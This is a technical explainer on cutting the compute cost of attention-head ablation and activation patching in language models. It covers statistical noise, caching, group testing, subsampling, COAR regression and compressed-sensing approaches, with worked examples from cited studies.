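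Sampling repeated answers takes extra passes. If the answer is a single token, the researcher can avoid sampling by using the probability of the right token as the score. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, Miller shows that this cuts the variance by two thirds, so a third as many questions give the same precision. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices less random, just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured and can even increase the variance between questions.

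Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. Prompt pairs built from a few sentence templates could have the same problem, and adding more names to the same templates wouldn't fix it.

A sweep also makes many comparisons at once. If a head has no effect, its measured drop exceeds three standard errors by chance about 0.135% of the time. Among 1,024 such heads, about 1.4 would pass this threshold on average, or 2.8 if rises count as well as drops. With a threshold of two standard errors, about 23 would pass on drops alone. These figures assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, which is only roughly true when removing a head changes just a few answers.

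Miller's sample-size formula can include this stricter threshold. For the head that costs 8 points, an 80% chance of clearing three standard errors requires

$$n = \frac{(3 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.1136}{0.08^2} \approx 262 \text{ questions}$$

A threshold of 3.9 standard errors would keep the chance of any false pass among the 1,024 heads to about 5%, but it would take about 400 questions per head. Retesting the heads that pass three standard errors on fresh questions takes less computation, because few heads pass. It also corrects a bias, because the heads with the largest measured effects tend to be those whose effects were inflated by chance.

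*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranked 144 heads by their effect on a copying task, then measured them again on held-out prompts to rule out luck. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.974). The top five heads had an average effect of 0.412 on the held-out prompts, compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched them. However, retesting on new prompts can't show that a head is specific to the behaviour. The same heads also mattered for arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks was within the range for random heads.

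Most heads also have some small effect on almost everything. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied how a language model with 1,600 heads assigns medical codes to hospital records, using gradients to choose which heads to ablate. As a check, Saha Roy measured the heads' effects at places in the text where the model was making no decision. Even after a correction for multiple comparisons, 309 heads had a significant positive effect there and 282 had a significant negative one. More prompts would only make such background effects more significant, so Saha Roy subtracted each head's background effect before ranking the heads. After this subtraction, no heads were significant when one half of the no-decision places was compared with the other half.

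### Making each test cheaper

Batching runs many copies of a prompt together, with a different component patched in each copy. The total arithmetic stays the same, but the hardware loads each weight once for the whole batch instead of once per test. On short prompts, loading weights can take longer than the arithmetic, so batching can save a lot of time, though memory limits the batch size.

Caching removes some of the computation. Patching a head in layer 20 cannot change layers 1 to 19, so the researcher can save the residual stream from the unpatched run and start at layer 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each test then runs 16.5 layers on average, and testing all 1,024 heads takes as much computation as 528 full passes.

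In a model that reads from left to right, patching one position cannot change earlier positions either, so a test can reuse the keys and values that the unpatched run computed for them. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swaps these saved values between a model and its fine-tuned version, and notes that a swap between identical models would change nothing. On a 100-token prompt, a test computes 50.5 positions on average. Together, the two savings reduce the computation for the 102,400 tests of heads at separate positions to the equivalent of about 26,700 full passes, roughly a quarter of the original amount.

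Caching reduces computation most when the researcher tests only the position where the model gives its answer. Saha Roy's prompts had about 106,000 tokens, but each ablation changed a head at only one token position. If everything before that position is cached, each test has to process just one token.

In a recurrent model such as EGG, the researcher would instead save the running state just before the patched position. This doesn't work in masked diffusion models, where each position also depends on later ones, but the researcher can still reuse the outputs of the layers before the patch.

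Rounding can make cached results slightly inexact. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that 16-bit runs with and without a cache diverged in three models, because rounding errors entered the stored keys and values. Using the same cache for the baseline and the patched run keeps this difference out of the measured effect. Lower precision would further reduce the compute needed for each pass, but would increase rounding error.

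Testing larger components reduces the number of tests, but not the compute each one takes. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary patching for whole layers, because there are few of them and a gradient estimate may be less accurate for such a large change. However, patching a whole layer locates the behaviour less precisely, and the effects of two opposing heads in that layer can cancel out.

A researcher can also test unpromising components on fewer prompts. Kramár and colleagues describe a search that tests every component on one prompt pair, ranks them by the effects seen so far, and tests the highest-ranked on all the pairs. It then repeats this for the remaining components. With 1,024 heads and 100 pairs, each round takes about 1,000 passes for the one-pair tests and another 1,000 to test the top ten heads on all the pairs. This works well if a head's effect appears on most pairs,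 but a head that matters for only a few prompts may not be fully tested until many rounds later.

### Screening before testing

An observational score takes less compute because it only reads values the model computes anyway. One forward pass per prompt gives every head's attention pattern, so a researcher can rank all the heads at once and intervene only on the top few.

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, September 2026) used this approach on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads. Each prompt listed three pairs of items, such as a letter with a colour, and later repeated one of the letters. Erramilli measured how much more strongly the model predicted the matching colour than the other two, kept only prompts on which the model already predicted the right answer by a clear margin, and used separate prompts for each stage of the selection.

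Erramilli ranked the 784 heads by how much more they attended to the right item than to the wrong ones, then mean-ablated the top 32 one at a time. From these, Erramilli chose eight heads, at most two per layer, using the low end of each effect's confidence interval so that one lucky measurement would not be enough. Erramilli then compared the eight heads with eight controls on 256 new prompts. Each control came from the same layer as its counterpart and had a similar output size, but attended little to the right item. Removing the chosen heads reduced the model's preference by 3.45, while removing the controls reduced it by 0.17. Setting the heads to zero instead reduced it by 4.08 and 0.53, respectively.

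This is strong evidence that the eight heads matter, and finding them took 32 single-head tests instead of 784. But Erramilli never tested the other 752 heads one at a time. If one of them supports the behaviour without attending much to the right item, the screen discarded it and the later tests could not have found it.

Other results suggest that this risk is real. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) scored heads by a well-known attention pattern for continuing repeated text, in which a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Removing the top five heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability to continue repeated text, depending on the model. Some of the heads that this selection missed may have ranked sixth or lower, so the score may be sound even though the cutoff was too strict.

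*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) shows that the score can also fail. It tested sets of heads chosen for their attention to images in models that process images and text. When the score measured attention from the words of the question, removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets from the same layers. When it measured attention from the last token of the prompt, none of the four chosen sets was more necessary than random ones. A researcher could not have told which version worked from the attention scores alone.

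Another measure, the direct effect, is how much a component's own output raises the right answer's score, ignoring anything later components do with that output. Kramár and colleagues point out that the direct effect is easy to compute for every component at once, but is zero for all components at positions before the answer. It therefore misses heads that gather information for later heads to use.

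Testing a random sample of the discarded heads is an obvious safeguard, but a small sample can miss many important heads. If Erramilli had tested 32 of the 752 discarded heads at random and found no large effects, more than 60 important heads could still have remained at the 95% confidence level. Testing the discarded heads in groups would cover more of them with each pass.

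## Testing components in groups and splitting the groups that matter

A single forward pass can patch many components as easily as one. If patching 20 heads together leaves the output unchanged, a researcher can set all 20 aside after one test. This assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of patching a group is the sum of the effects of patching each member separately.

### Blocks

Kramár and colleagues call the simplest version Blocks. The researcher shuffles the components, divides them into blocks of equal size and patches all the members of a block in the same run, giving each its value from the other prompt. The researcher then ranks the blocks by the absolute size of their effects and tests the members of the strongest block one at a time, then those of the next, until the budget of passes runs out. A block with a weak effect stays on the list but moves towards the end.

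Suppose $k$ of $N$ components matter and each block has $B$ members. Then

$$\text{tests} \approx \frac{N}{B} + kB$$

The first term counts the blocks. The second counts the members of the at most $k$ blocks that contain an important component. The derivative with respect to $B$ is $-N/B^2 + k$, which is zero when $B = \sqrt{N/k}$. At that block size, the two terms are equal and the total is $2\sqrt{Nk}$.

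With 1,024 heads of which two matter, the best block size is about 23. The researcher patches 45 blocks and then up to 46 single heads, for at most 91 tests instead of 1,024. Nobody knows $k$ in advance, but a poor guess adds few tests. Blocks of 10 would take up to 123 tests, and blocks of 50 up to 121. Kramár and colleagues tried sizes from 2 to 250 and kept the one that found the largest effects with the least compute. They could do this only because they had already measured the true effects, so their results somewhat overstate how well Blocks performs.

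These counts are for one prompt pair, and 100 pairs would take 100 times as many passes. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend Blocks mainly for a single pair, for example to test every layer at every position of a long prompt. With 32 layers and 1,000 positions, there are 32,000 combinations, and if ten of them matter, Blocks needs about 1,130 tests. For many pairs, they prefer random subsets of components.

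### Splitting blocks repeatedly

The Hierarchical method, also from Kramár and colleagues, nests small blocks of components inside larger ones. The researcher first adds the largest blocks to a priority queue, a list that returns its most promising entry first. At each step, the researcher takes one block out and patches it. If the block is a single component, the researcher records its effect. Otherwise, the researcher splits the block and adds the parts to the queue, with the whole block's effect as their priority. A part's priority can never exceed that of the larger blocks it came from. This rule limits how long a block can wait when the researcher patches many blocks in one batch.

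Kramár and colleagues split each block into three. If only one component matters, splitting into $b$ parts takes $b$ tests at each of $\log_b N$ levels. The total, $b \log_b N$, is smallest when $b$ is about 2.7. For 1,024 heads, the formula gives about 19 tests with three parts and 20 with two, so the choice between them makes little difference.

The tests are easier to count when each group is split in half. Splitting 1,024 heads down to single heads then takes ten levels. If two heads matter and the first split separates them, the first level takes two tests and each of the other nine takes four, for a total of 38.

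The table compares the two methods when the important heads are spread in the worst possible way. Blocks is given the best block size for each row, which favours it. The last column shows the fewest yes-or-no tests with which any method could guarantee finding the important heads.

| Important heads out of 1,024 | Blocks | Repeated halving | Minimum for yes-or-no tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 38 | 19 |
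| 8 | 182 | 126 | 65 |
| 32 | 363 | 382 | 202 |
| 128 | 726 | 1,022 | 552 |

Halving loses its advantage when about 32 heads are important, and at 128 it takes as many tests as testing every head individually. Its advantage is greatest when the model has far more components. If additivity held, finding 100 important combinations of neuron and position among the 2.7 billion in Chinchilla 70B would take about a million tests with Blocks and about 5,000 with halving.

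Kramár and colleagues tried both methods on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Both methods found the largest effects in fewer passes than testing components in random order, but they needed more passes than attribution patching, which can also be used on these models because they are differentiable.

### What group testing assumes

Both methods have precedents in group testing. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces the field to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that the US Army mix blood samples from many recruits and run one syphilis test on the mixture. Doctors would test each recruit in the pool only if the result was positive, since a negative result cleared them all. Dorfman's scheme has the same optimal pool size as Blocks and needs the same number of tests, $2\sqrt{Nk}$.

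Later schemes split positive pools in half, with a shortcut that saves nearly half the tests. If a pool contains an infected sample and its first half tests negative, the second half must contain the sample and doesn't need its own test. Starting from $k$ separate pools, finding $k$ infected samples among $N$ takes about $k \log_2(N/k)$ tests plus a small multiple of $k$. For two heads out of 1,024, the main term is 18. This is close to the theoretical minimum of 19, because there are 523,776 possible pairs and 18 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 262,144.

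The result requires a test that is always positive when the pool contains at least one infected sample and always negative otherwise. With the shortcut, a single false negative sends the search into the wrong half. The Hierarchical method is safer against such errors because it measures every part and only postpones the weak ones.

The important items must also be rare. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no scheme can guarantee to beat individual testing when at least 36.9% of the items are infected. Simple schemes lose their advantage at much lower rates. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020), which looks for the causes of software failures by intervening on groups of conditions in a program, puts the limit for binary search at $N/\log_2 N$ causes, or about 100 for 1,024 heads.

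Patching returns a number instead of a yes or no, so each test could in principle tell us more. If every test counted the infected samples in the pool, the number of tests needed would fall by a factor of roughly $\log k$. But components differ in the size and direction of their effects, so we can't tell from a group's total effect how many of its components contributed.

### Effects that cancel

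Suppose patching one head raises the output measure by 0.30 and patching another lowers it by 0.28. If they share a block, the block's effect is 0.02, and the researcher will test both heads late or never. Such cancellation is a realistic danger. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) lists suppression and negative contributions among the main findings of research on attention heads, and the John and Mary task has known heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name.

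Large blocks make cancellation more likely. Two particular heads have a 2% chance of sharing a random block of 23, but a 50% chance of landing in the same half of the model. Repeating Blocks with a second shuffle guards against cancellation and adds only 45 tests. The two heads then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing a block both times.

Researchers who run computer simulations also need to find which of hundreds of inputs matter. *Sequential Bifurcation* (Bettonvil, 1989) describes a search that repeatedly splits groups of inputs, for models that are additive and whose effects have known signs. *Factor Screening for Simulation with Multiple Responses* (Shi, Kleijnen and Liu, 2012) identifies known signs as a basic assumption of all group screening, because they prevent effects within a group from cancelling out. In its simulation of a supply chain for car parts, it is safe to assume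 that more lorries mean shorter waits. But researchers who patch a network seldom know the sign of a head's effect before testing it.

Shi and colleagues also correct for interactions, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't explain. They pair each run with a mirror run, in which every high input is set low and every low input is set high, and combine the results so that interactions between pairs of inputs drop out. In patching, the equivalent is to average the effect of restoring a group in the corrupted run and the effect of breaking it in the clean run. Suppose an output of 1 needs both A and B. Restoring either one alone has an effect of 0 and breaking it has an effect of 1, so each averages 0.5. Restoring both has an effect of 1, and so does breaking both, so the pair averages 1, the sum of the separate averages. The averages are additive whenever components interact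 only in pairs, but they take twice as many passes, and effects of opposite sign within a group can still cancel.

Group testing with inhibitors deals with masking more directly. It adds a third kind of item, an inhibitor, which can turn a test negative even when the pool contains an infected sample. The usual remedy is to put each item into many random pools, so that some pools contain the infected sample without an inhibitor. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (2014) gives a scheme in which the number of tests grows as $d \log n$ for $d$ infected samples among $n$ items, as long as the number of inhibitors, $r$, is at most of the order of $d$. When inhibitors greatly outnumber infected samples, the number of tests grows as $(r^2/d)\log n$. With ten times as many inhibitors as infected samples, this term is about 100 times as large as $d \log n$.

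Other group-testing models resemble a neural network more closely. In *Learning Immune-Defectives Graph through Group Tests* (2015), an inhibitor masks only particular infected samples. These pairings are harder to find because a second infected sample in the pool can keep the test positive even when the first is masked. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2018) adds hybrid items, which can act as either infected samples or inhibitors, and proposes using the framework to classify excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the brain. An attention head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others would be a hybrid in this sense.

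Masking in networks is less severe than the analogy suggests. A classical inhibitor cancels any number of infected samples and gives a negative result when tested alone, whereas a head with an effect of −0.28 cancels only that much and shows up clearly when tested alone. It is still useful to test each component in several different groups, so that the same opposing component can't mask it every time.

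### Many small effects and overloaded blocks

A block can also look important when no single member is. Twenty-three heads with effects of 0.01 each add up to 0.23, which looks similar to the effect of one strong head. With Blocks, the researcher then runs 23 tests to discover this.

Splitting better handles blocks that combine many small effects. Suppose one half of the model contains 512 heads with effects of 0.001 each, for a total of 0.512, while the other half contains a single head with an effect of 0.30. The Hierarchical method splits the 512-head half first because its total effect is larger, but each of the two resulting parts has an effect of only 0.256. The search then moves to the other half, where the block containing the strong head keeps its effect of 0.30 at every split.

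Small effects in both directions are harder to deal with, and Saha Roy's hundreds of significant background effects suggest they are common. If heads typically have effects of about 0.02 with random signs, the sum over a block of $B$ heads is typically about $0.02\sqrt{B}$. This is 0.10 for a block of 23 and 0.45 for a block of 512, so an effect of 0.30 stands out in the small block but not in the large one.

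Intervening on a large block of components can also break the model. Setting half the heads to zero may leave it unable to produce sensible text. Both halves then look essential, and the test can't locate the behaviour. Patching in values from another prompt disrupts the model less, since patching every component reproduces the run on that prompt. But a half-patched model still combines activations that may never occur together, and the effect of patching the block may be far from the sum of the effects of patching each component separately. When Kramár and colleagues patched random subsets, they settled on subsets with 1% or 3% of the components because larger ones consistently did worse.

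Starting with moderately small blocks avoids much of this trouble and requires few extra tests. If a researcher first tests 32 blocks of 32 heads and then repeatedly halves the important ones, finding two heads takes at most 52 tests, compared with 38 when starting from halves. The chance that two particular heads share a starting block falls from 50% to 3%.

### A divide-and-conquer search over attention heads

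*Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification* (Darm, Xie and Riccardi, 2025) used almost this design on Llama-3.1-8B, with each layer's 32 heads as a starting block. The task was to judge whether a spacecraft design met a written requirement, and the model's output was "yes" far too often. The model is differentiable, but using only forward passes kept memory use low enough for two consumer graphics cards.

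They tested each group by steering it rather than patching it. Steering adds a fixed vector to a head's output, in this case the difference between the head's average activations on examples with and without the desired behaviour. If steering a whole layer improved the answers enough, they split its heads into two neighbouring halves, tested each half and kept splitting until they reached single heads. A second stage combined the best groups from different parts of the model.

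Cancellation should be less common with this design than with patching, because it pushes every head in a direction associated with the desired behaviour. But each test takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write out its reasoning for about 32 validation examples at several steering strengths.

Most layers had little influence, and the search identified head 24 in layer 14. Darm and colleagues then tested the steered model on 40 new examples, half of which met the requirement. They measured precision, the share of the model's yes answers that were right, and recall, the share of fulfilled requirements it identified.

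| Model | Answers per question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Head 24 steered | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Head 24 steered, majority vote | 6 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Heads 21, 22 and 24 steered | 1 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The perfect precision is weak evidence. With a recall of 0.07, the model recognised only one or two of the 20 fulfilled requirements in a typical run, and one or two random yes answers would all be right 25 to 50% of the time. The search also seems to have overfitted its small validation set, because the three-head combination ranked first there but did worse than head 24 alone on the new examples. Darm and colleagues acknowledge that the test set is small.

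Even a larger test set would show only that steering head 24 works, and the search could still have missed better heads in the layers it dropped. To check this, Darm and colleagues would have had to steer all 1,024 heads one at a time, and they report no such comparison. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a full sweep on two versions of a model that also has 1,024 heads. The sweep used both mean ablation and patching on nine tasks, and measured only the loss on the correct answer's tokens.

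## Estimating all components from random subsets

A researcher can patch many random subsets of components and estimate each component's effect from all the results together, instead of splitting the groups that affect the behaviour. Every run then provides evidence about every component.

### Subsampling

Kramár and colleagues call the simplest version Subsampling. In each run, the researcher draws a prompt pair at random and puts each component into the subset with probability $p$, independently of the others. The researcher then gives every component in the subset its value from the other prompt and records the change in the output. Let $S_k$ be the subset in run $k$ and $I(S_k)$ the change it causes. The estimated effect of component $n$ is

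$$\hat{I}(n) = \underset{k:\, n \in S_k}{\text{mean}}\; I(S_k) \;-\; \underset{k:\, n \notin S_k}{\text{mean}}\; I(S_k)$$

If effects are additive, the other components contribute the same amount to both means, apart from chance, so the difference between the means is the effect of $n$ alone. The method needs only a few running totals for each component, so it is practical even for millions of neurons.

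Kramár and colleagues also worked out the error when components interact in pairs. Let $\sigma_{nj}$ be the interaction between $n$ and $j$. In runs that include $n$, another component $j$ is present with probability $p$, and it then contributes its own effect plus $\sigma_{nj}$. In runs without $n$, it contributes only its own effect. Everything else is the same on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{I}(n)] = I(n) + p \sum_{j \neq n} \sigma_{nj}$$

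The bias is $p$ times the component's summed interactions. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, so breaking one has no effect but breaking both lowers the output measure by 1. Their interaction is then −1, and Subsampling estimates each head's effect as −0.03 when $p$ is 3% and −0.5 when $p$ is 50%. Kramár and colleagues treat this bias as an error because they want the effect of each component alone, and they got their best results with $p$ at 1% or 3%. A researcher who wants to find redundant heads might prefer a larger value. Because the sum includes interactions with all the other components, many weak interactions can add up to a large bias even when $p$ is small.

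Chance adds a second error, because each run patches a different set of other components. If effects are additive and similar on all prompt pairs, then after $m$ runs

$$\text{standard error of } \hat{I}(n) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \neq n} I(j)^2}$$

Suppose 1,023 other heads have effects of about 0.02 each, so their squares add up to 0.41. The standard error is then 0.064 after 100 runs and 0.02 after 1,000. A hundred runs are enough to pick out a head with an effect of 0.30, but even 1,000 runs can't rank the small heads. The value of $p$ cancels out here, because larger subsets test each component more often but also add more noise from the others. However, $p$ still can't be too small, because prompt pairs differ and a component that appears in only a few runs is tested on only a few pairs.

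Subsampling saves the most compute when the researcher has many prompt pairs. A sweep over 1,024 heads and 100 pairs takes 102,400 patched runs, while subsampling can spread 1,000 patched runs over the same pairs, with another 200 passes for the unpatched prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it for sets of prompts. The same runs can also help bound the effects of components that another search missed. The advantage is smaller on a single pair, partly because a random subset of 20 heads almost always includes one in the first few layers, so the run has to start near the beginning of the model and caching no longer helps much.

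### Regression on random ablations

Taking the difference between two means ignores which other components were in each subset. If a component happened to appear in the same subsets as a very important one, its estimate includes part of the important component's effect. A regression corrects for this by fitting all the effects at once.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a regression method called COAR (component attribution via regression), which explains a model's output on one input at a time. The researcher removes a random fraction of the components, runs the model on the input and records the output, then repeats this thousands of times. Ordinary least squares then fits a score $w_i$ for each component and a constant $b$:

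$$\text{output after ablating } S \approx b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i$$

The output measure is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. The regression needs only the list of ablated components and the output from each run, so the model can be non-differentiable. Shah and colleagues say COAR suits models ranging from random forests, which have no gradients, to deep networks. Their main experiments used three ordinary image classifiers, in which they ablated components by setting weights to zero.

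| Network and dataset | Components | Ablated in each run | Runs per image | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

Shah and colleagues tested the scores by ablating new random subsets and comparing the actual outputs with the predicted ones. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of single ablations. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each method explains, about 42% and 12%.

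Single ablations do badly here because they measure each filter in an otherwise intact network, while the test removes 1,136 filters at once. COAR has an advantage because it learns from the same kind of damage, but it also beat single ablations when the test removed a different fraction of the filters than training did. Its accuracy declines as the test moves away from the training conditions. On CIFAR-10, where training removed 10% of the filters, the correlation was 0.74 when the test also removed 10%, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

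COAR needed more runs than a sweep in all three experiments. A sweep of the ResNet-50 would take 22,720 passes per image, compared with COAR's 100,000. The extra passes gave better predictions of joint ablations, but a sweep gives the exact answer if a researcher only wants to know which filter matters most on its own. Shah and colleagues report that two to five times fewer runs gave scores of similar quality. With five times fewer, the ResNet-50 would need 20,000 runs, slightly fewer than a sweep, and the vision transformer would need 40,000, about half as many as a sweep. They still list the number of forward passes as a limitation. They also used the scores to choose edits, in a procedure called COAR-Edit.

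Joint ablations can also reveal components that a sweep would miss. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted COAR to find the heads that carry information from an image to the text. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. To ablate a head, they replaced its keys and values for the image with averages from other images, so the head could still attend to the text.

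Ablating one head at a time found very little. On 80% of the images, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score. Kim and colleagues then ablated a random 75% of the heads, 10,000 times per image, and fitted a regression to the results. In every model, the regression explained on average more than 77% of the variation in held-out ablations.

To check the ranking, they ablated every head, then restored heads in order of their scores until the answer regained 80% of its original score. They also ablated heads in the intact model, in the same order, until the answer had only 20% of its original score. In both tests, the regression's ranking needed fewer heads than rankings by single ablation or by attention to the image. The first test resembles the conditions in which they fitted the regression, but the second starts from an intact model, so that resemblance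 alone does not explain the advantage.

Ablating more than half the heads in each run gave better rankings than ablating fewer. Kramár and colleagues found the opposite, and the bias formula may explain the difference. With most heads missing, a head's score includes much of its interaction with the others, and these interactions matter when several heads carry the same information. Kim and colleagues wanted to find heads that work together, while Kramár and colleagues wanted to recover effects measured one at a time. The method used 10,000 runs, about ten times as many as a sweep over the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One image took 0.81 GPU-hours, and 200 images took about 160.

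### Using fewer runs than components

Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as components, because otherwise many different sets of effects fit the data equally well. Compressed sensing can recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are zero. Bair and colleagues used it to find the attention heads behind abilities such as maths and coding.

This example tests six heads, A to F, in only four runs, each of which ablates three heads. The last column gives the change in accuracy from the intact model.

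| Run | Heads ablated | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | −30 points |
| 2 | A, D, E | −30 points |
| 3 | B, D, F | 0 |
| 4 | C, E, F | 0 |

The simplest explanation is that A has an effect of −30 and the other heads have none. But the results also fit if B, C, D and E each have an effect of −15 and F has an effect of +30. The absolute effects add up to 30 in the first explanation and 90 in the second, so a method that penalises large totals would select the first. With so few runs, subsampling would wrongly give F an effect of +30 and make it look as important as A, because the two runs with F average 0 and the two without it average −30.

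Bair and colleagues did the same with 1,024 heads and as few as 100 runs. They recorded the ablations in a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per run and one column per head, where an entry of 1 means that the run set the head's output to zero. The vector $y$ holds the accuracy in each run, and $x$ holds the unknown effects. The Lasso, a form of regression that favours zeros, finds

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\left\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

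Here $M$ is the number of runs and $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, which the regression estimates together with the effects. The first term penalises a poor fit to the measured accuracies. The second term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the effects' absolute values, so a head gets a non-zero effect only if this improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

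The method assumes that few heads matter (sparsity) and that their effects roughly add up. If $k$ of $N$ heads matter, then under compressed sensing theory the number of runs needed grows as $k \log(N/k)$. For five heads out of 1,024, this is about 27, multiplied by an unknown constant. Bair and colleagues use this result only as informal motivation. They treat interactions between heads as noise, whereas the related method ProxySPEX estimates them. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) used the same kind of regression to rank 1,152 heads in a system where one model passes internal information to another. It describes the additive model as a way to rank heads and does not assume that they act independently.

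The choice of subsets matters when there are so few runs. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs that each ablated 2% of the heads, or about 20. If every head had an independent 2% chance of being ablated in each run, about 13% of them, or 136 heads, would never be ablated. They therefore balanced the subsets so that each head was ablated in about two runs.

Two runs are enough to find only the strongest heads. Ablating five random heads lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points between draws. If effects add up, the standard deviation for 20 random heads is about 12 points, and an average over two runs has a standard error of 8 or 9 points. The most important maths head has an effect of 28 points, which is large enough to detect despite this noise, but the effects of weak heads are too small.

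### What 100 evaluations cost

Bair and colleagues compared their method with a single sweep and with the greedy search, which repeats the sweep after each head it removes. For each method, they removed the five heads it chose from Llama-3.1-8B and measured the model's accuracy on maths (GSM8K) and coding (MBPP), how many swear words it produced when asked for them, and its success at rhyming.

| Method | Maths | Coding | Swearing | Rhyming |
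|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, 5,120 evaluations | −55.4 | −20.0 | −87.5 | −59.3 |
| Single sweep, 1,024 evaluations | −47.9 | −17.0 | −59.9 | −43.4 |
| Balanced subsets, 100 or 200 evaluations | −48.4 | −16.0 | −85.4 | −34.5 |
| Unbalanced subsets, 100 to 400 evaluations | −39.5 | −9.4 | −85.4 | −28.3 |

For maths, 100 evaluations with balanced subsets did as much damage as a full sweep, but this was a favourable result. Over three random seeds, the average fall was 40.6 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The average fall was 44.1 points with 200 evaluations and 52.4 with 300. On rhyming, the balanced method did clearly worse than the sweep.

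Each evaluation also covers a whole set of questions, so with 100 questions, the 100 evaluations require 10,000 written answers. That takes about 1.5 million forward passes, roughly a tenth of the number the sweep takes.

Testing 1,000 subsets on 10 questions each, instead of 100 subsets on 100 questions each, would probably work better for the same total of 10,000 answers. If effects are additive, the noise from the other ablated heads depends on the number of subsets, while the noise from the questions depends on the total number of answers. More subsets would therefore reduce the noise from the other heads without increasing the noise from the questions. Subsampling goes furthest in this direction by drawing a new prompt pair for every subset. Bair and colleagues say they did not tune the number of questions extensively.

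The count of 100 evaluations also leaves out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 subsets with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads ablated, then keeping the combination whose top five heads do the most damage. With new subsets for each of the nine combinations, this takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the sweep it is meant to replace. Reusing subsets would cut this to about 900. The best settings varied between models and tasks, so a researcher can't simply copy them. The method saves most of the evaluations only if a rough choice of settings is good enough, or if the model has many more components than the 1,024 heads here.

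### Damage across models

Bair and colleagues used the balanced method on six models. The table shows the effect of removing the top five maths heads, averaged over three seeds. The last column is the average change on four general tests of language and knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy when intact | Fall in points | Share of accuracy lost | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% | −1.0 |
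| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% | −1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% | −1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% | −0.2 |

The damage was large and mostly limited to maths. Zeroing the heads that the method found with GSM8K also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple arithmetic by 60.2 points, and zeroing those it found with arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36.3 points, so the result does not depend on using zero.

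Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate abilities in fewer heads, because removing five heads lowers their accuracy by more points. The maths results don't support this well, since small models have fewer points to lose. As a share of the original accuracy, the loss gets smaller as the Llama models get larger, and it shows no consistent trend in the Qwen models.

The heads are necessary for maths in these models but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads and removed most of the others, and the models performed poorly.

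### Different heads, similar damage

The balanced method often chose different heads from a sweep but did as much damage. Bair and colleagues took the top five maths heads from a single sweep of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many were also in their method's top five. The average share (recall) was 0.33 with 100 evaluations, 0.40 with 200 and 0.53 with 300, or 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 heads out of five. Five heads chosen at random would match 0.02 heads on average.

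Bair and colleagues' explanation is that only two heads matter much. Removing head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 lowers GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points, which is most of the drop from removing all five. Earlier research on arithmetic in the same model found that one of these heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. That finding is good independent evidence that the method found meaningful components.

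The lists of heads for each task fit this explanation. The greedy search, the single sweep and both compressed sensing variants chose the same two maths heads. For each of coding, swearing and rhyming, only one head appeared in all four lists. Removing just one of the five swearing heads cut the number of swear words by 81.8%, almost as much as removing all five (85.4%).

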